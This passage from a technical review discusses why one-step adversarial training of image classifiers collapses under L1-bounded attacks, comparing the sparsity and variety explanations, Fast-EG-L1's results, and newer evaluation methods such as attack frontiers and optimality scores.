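In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) also blame the problem on the update that moves only the k steepest coordinates, but for a somewhat different reason. They find that this update strongly favours sparse perturbations, so the network overfits to them and remains vulnerable to denser ones.

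The two accounts lead to different predictions for an attack that changes a fixed but larger number of coordinates at each step. SLIDE with 154 coordinates should fail if the problem is a lack of variety, since it follows the same rigid rule, but it should work if the problem is sparsity. It did not collapse, which favours the account by Jiang and colleagues. However, the test does not fully separate the two accounts, because denser steps also leave more room for variety. Ten steps of 31 coordinates can change between 31 and 310 coordinates in total, while ten steps of 154 can change between 154 and 1,540.

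In training, L1-APGD starts with 154 coordinates, the same number as the denser SLIDE, so its success could come from the dense start, the adaptive support or its larger steps.

The method that Jiang and colleagues propose, Fast-EG-L1, drops the selection of coordinates altogether. It takes one step along the whole gradient and projects the result onto an L1 ball:

    δ = projection of δ + √ε · g/‖g‖₂ onto the L1 ball of radius 2ε

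At ε = 12, the step has an L2 length of 3.46. If the gradient entries behave like independent Gaussian draws, the step's L1 norm is about 153, far above the training ball's radius of 24. When the attack starts from the original image, the soft threshold then leaves about 770 non-zero coordinates in the perturbation, 25 times as many as one SLIDE step changes. Real gradients are more concentrated, so the true number is probably lower.

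Training this way avoided the collapse. The network reached 50.27% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 12 after 0.67 hours of training. In the same comparison, training with L1-APGD reached 55.77% but took 2.58 hours. Six other fast methods reached between 31.84% and 48.35%.

These results are consistent with the sparsity account, but Fast-EG-L1 also doubles the training radius, and much of its accuracy depends on that. With a training radius of 12, robust accuracy was 38.15% and clean accuracy was 69.70%. At 18 they were 48.85% and 78.35%, and at 24 they were 50.27% and 76.14%. Radii above 24 lowered both. A larger ball makes the training attack stronger, but also denser, because the threshold removes fewer entries. By the same Gaussian estimate, a radius of 12 leaves about 430 coordinates. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of attack strength from that of density.

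The 2021 sweep over the number of coordinates SLIDE changes per step also fits, but only weakly. Both networks by Maini and colleagues, whose attack moves 5 to 20 coordinates per step, were more vulnerable to 92 coordinates per step than to 31, but so was Croce and Hein's own network, despite its adaptive training.

Sparsity cannot fully explain why one-step training collapses under every norm, because the collapse also happens under an L0 limit, which caps the number of changed pixels. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, attribute the L0 collapse to one-step attacks choosing poor locations for the changes. They also find that the loss is less smooth in L0 training than under the other norms. An L1 attack that changes a few coordinates per step also has to choose locations, so part of its failure could have the same cause.

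### Evaluation practice and L1 accuracy since 2021

L1-AutoAttack remains in use, but recent work questions the reliance on one radius and one fixed ensemble. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose plotting robust accuracy against the radius, because the curves of two networks can cross. In the 2021 figures, for example, one run of L1-APGD left the two networks by Maini and colleagues with robust accuracies of 50.4% and 49.7% at radius 12, but the order reversed at radius 16, with 38.9% and 40.9%. A minimum-norm attack such as FMN can produce the whole curve in a single run.

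Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack gives no sign of how far its result is from the best that known attacks could achieve. Their reference is the attack frontier, which takes for each image the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in a large pool has found. They then compare areas under the curves:

    optimality = (R − area for the attack) / (R − area for the frontier)

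R is the clean accuracy multiplied by the radius at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. If the clean accuracy is 0.9 and the frontier reaches zero at radius 20, R is 18. If the area under the curve is 9 for the attack and 8 for the frontier, the optimality is (18 − 9)/(18 − 8), or 0.9. An attack scores 1 only if its curve matches the frontier everywhere.

Each step in building an ensemble adds the attack, or the extra queries for an attack already included, that raises average optimality most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass. On 13 networks not used to choose the ensembles, the L1 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 with 4,000 queries per image and on all 13 with 12,000. The larger allowance exceeds the 9,250 passes that L1-AutoAttack can use on a resistant image, so some of the gain probably comes from extra computation.

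The frontier misses any adversarial example that every attack in its pool misses. If the pool contains only gradient attacks, they could score close to 1 on a network like the one by Xiao and colleagues and still miss most of the adversarial examples that a black-box search finds. The comparison with Square Attack is therefore still needed when the score is high.

No public ranking gives the best current L1 accuracy. RobustBench has no L1 track, and Scionis and colleagues find that the other available benchmarks also lack sparse perturbations. Croce and Hein's 60.3% was the highest L1-AutoAttack figure among their twelve networks in 2021, 8.4 points ahead of the next. That network was a ResNet-18, which is small by present standards. The L2 networks in Bunzel's 2026 audit include a WideResNet-70-16 with 87.28% robust accuracy at radius 0.5, and a network of that size might well exceed 60%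 under L1 with suitable training.

Recent training papers often report L1 accuracy as part of a combined goal. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to an existing method for training against several norms. It tests a ResNet-18 with AutoAttack under L-infinity, L2 and L1, with an L1 radius of 12, and claims the best union accuracy to date for two combinations of radii. Union accuracy is the share of images that resist the attacks under all three norms. It cannot exceed L1 accuracy and may be far below it, so a record union accuracy does not imply a record L1 accuracy. Comparing such a network with the 2021 results requires its separate L1 accuracy, the L1 radius and the attack used.
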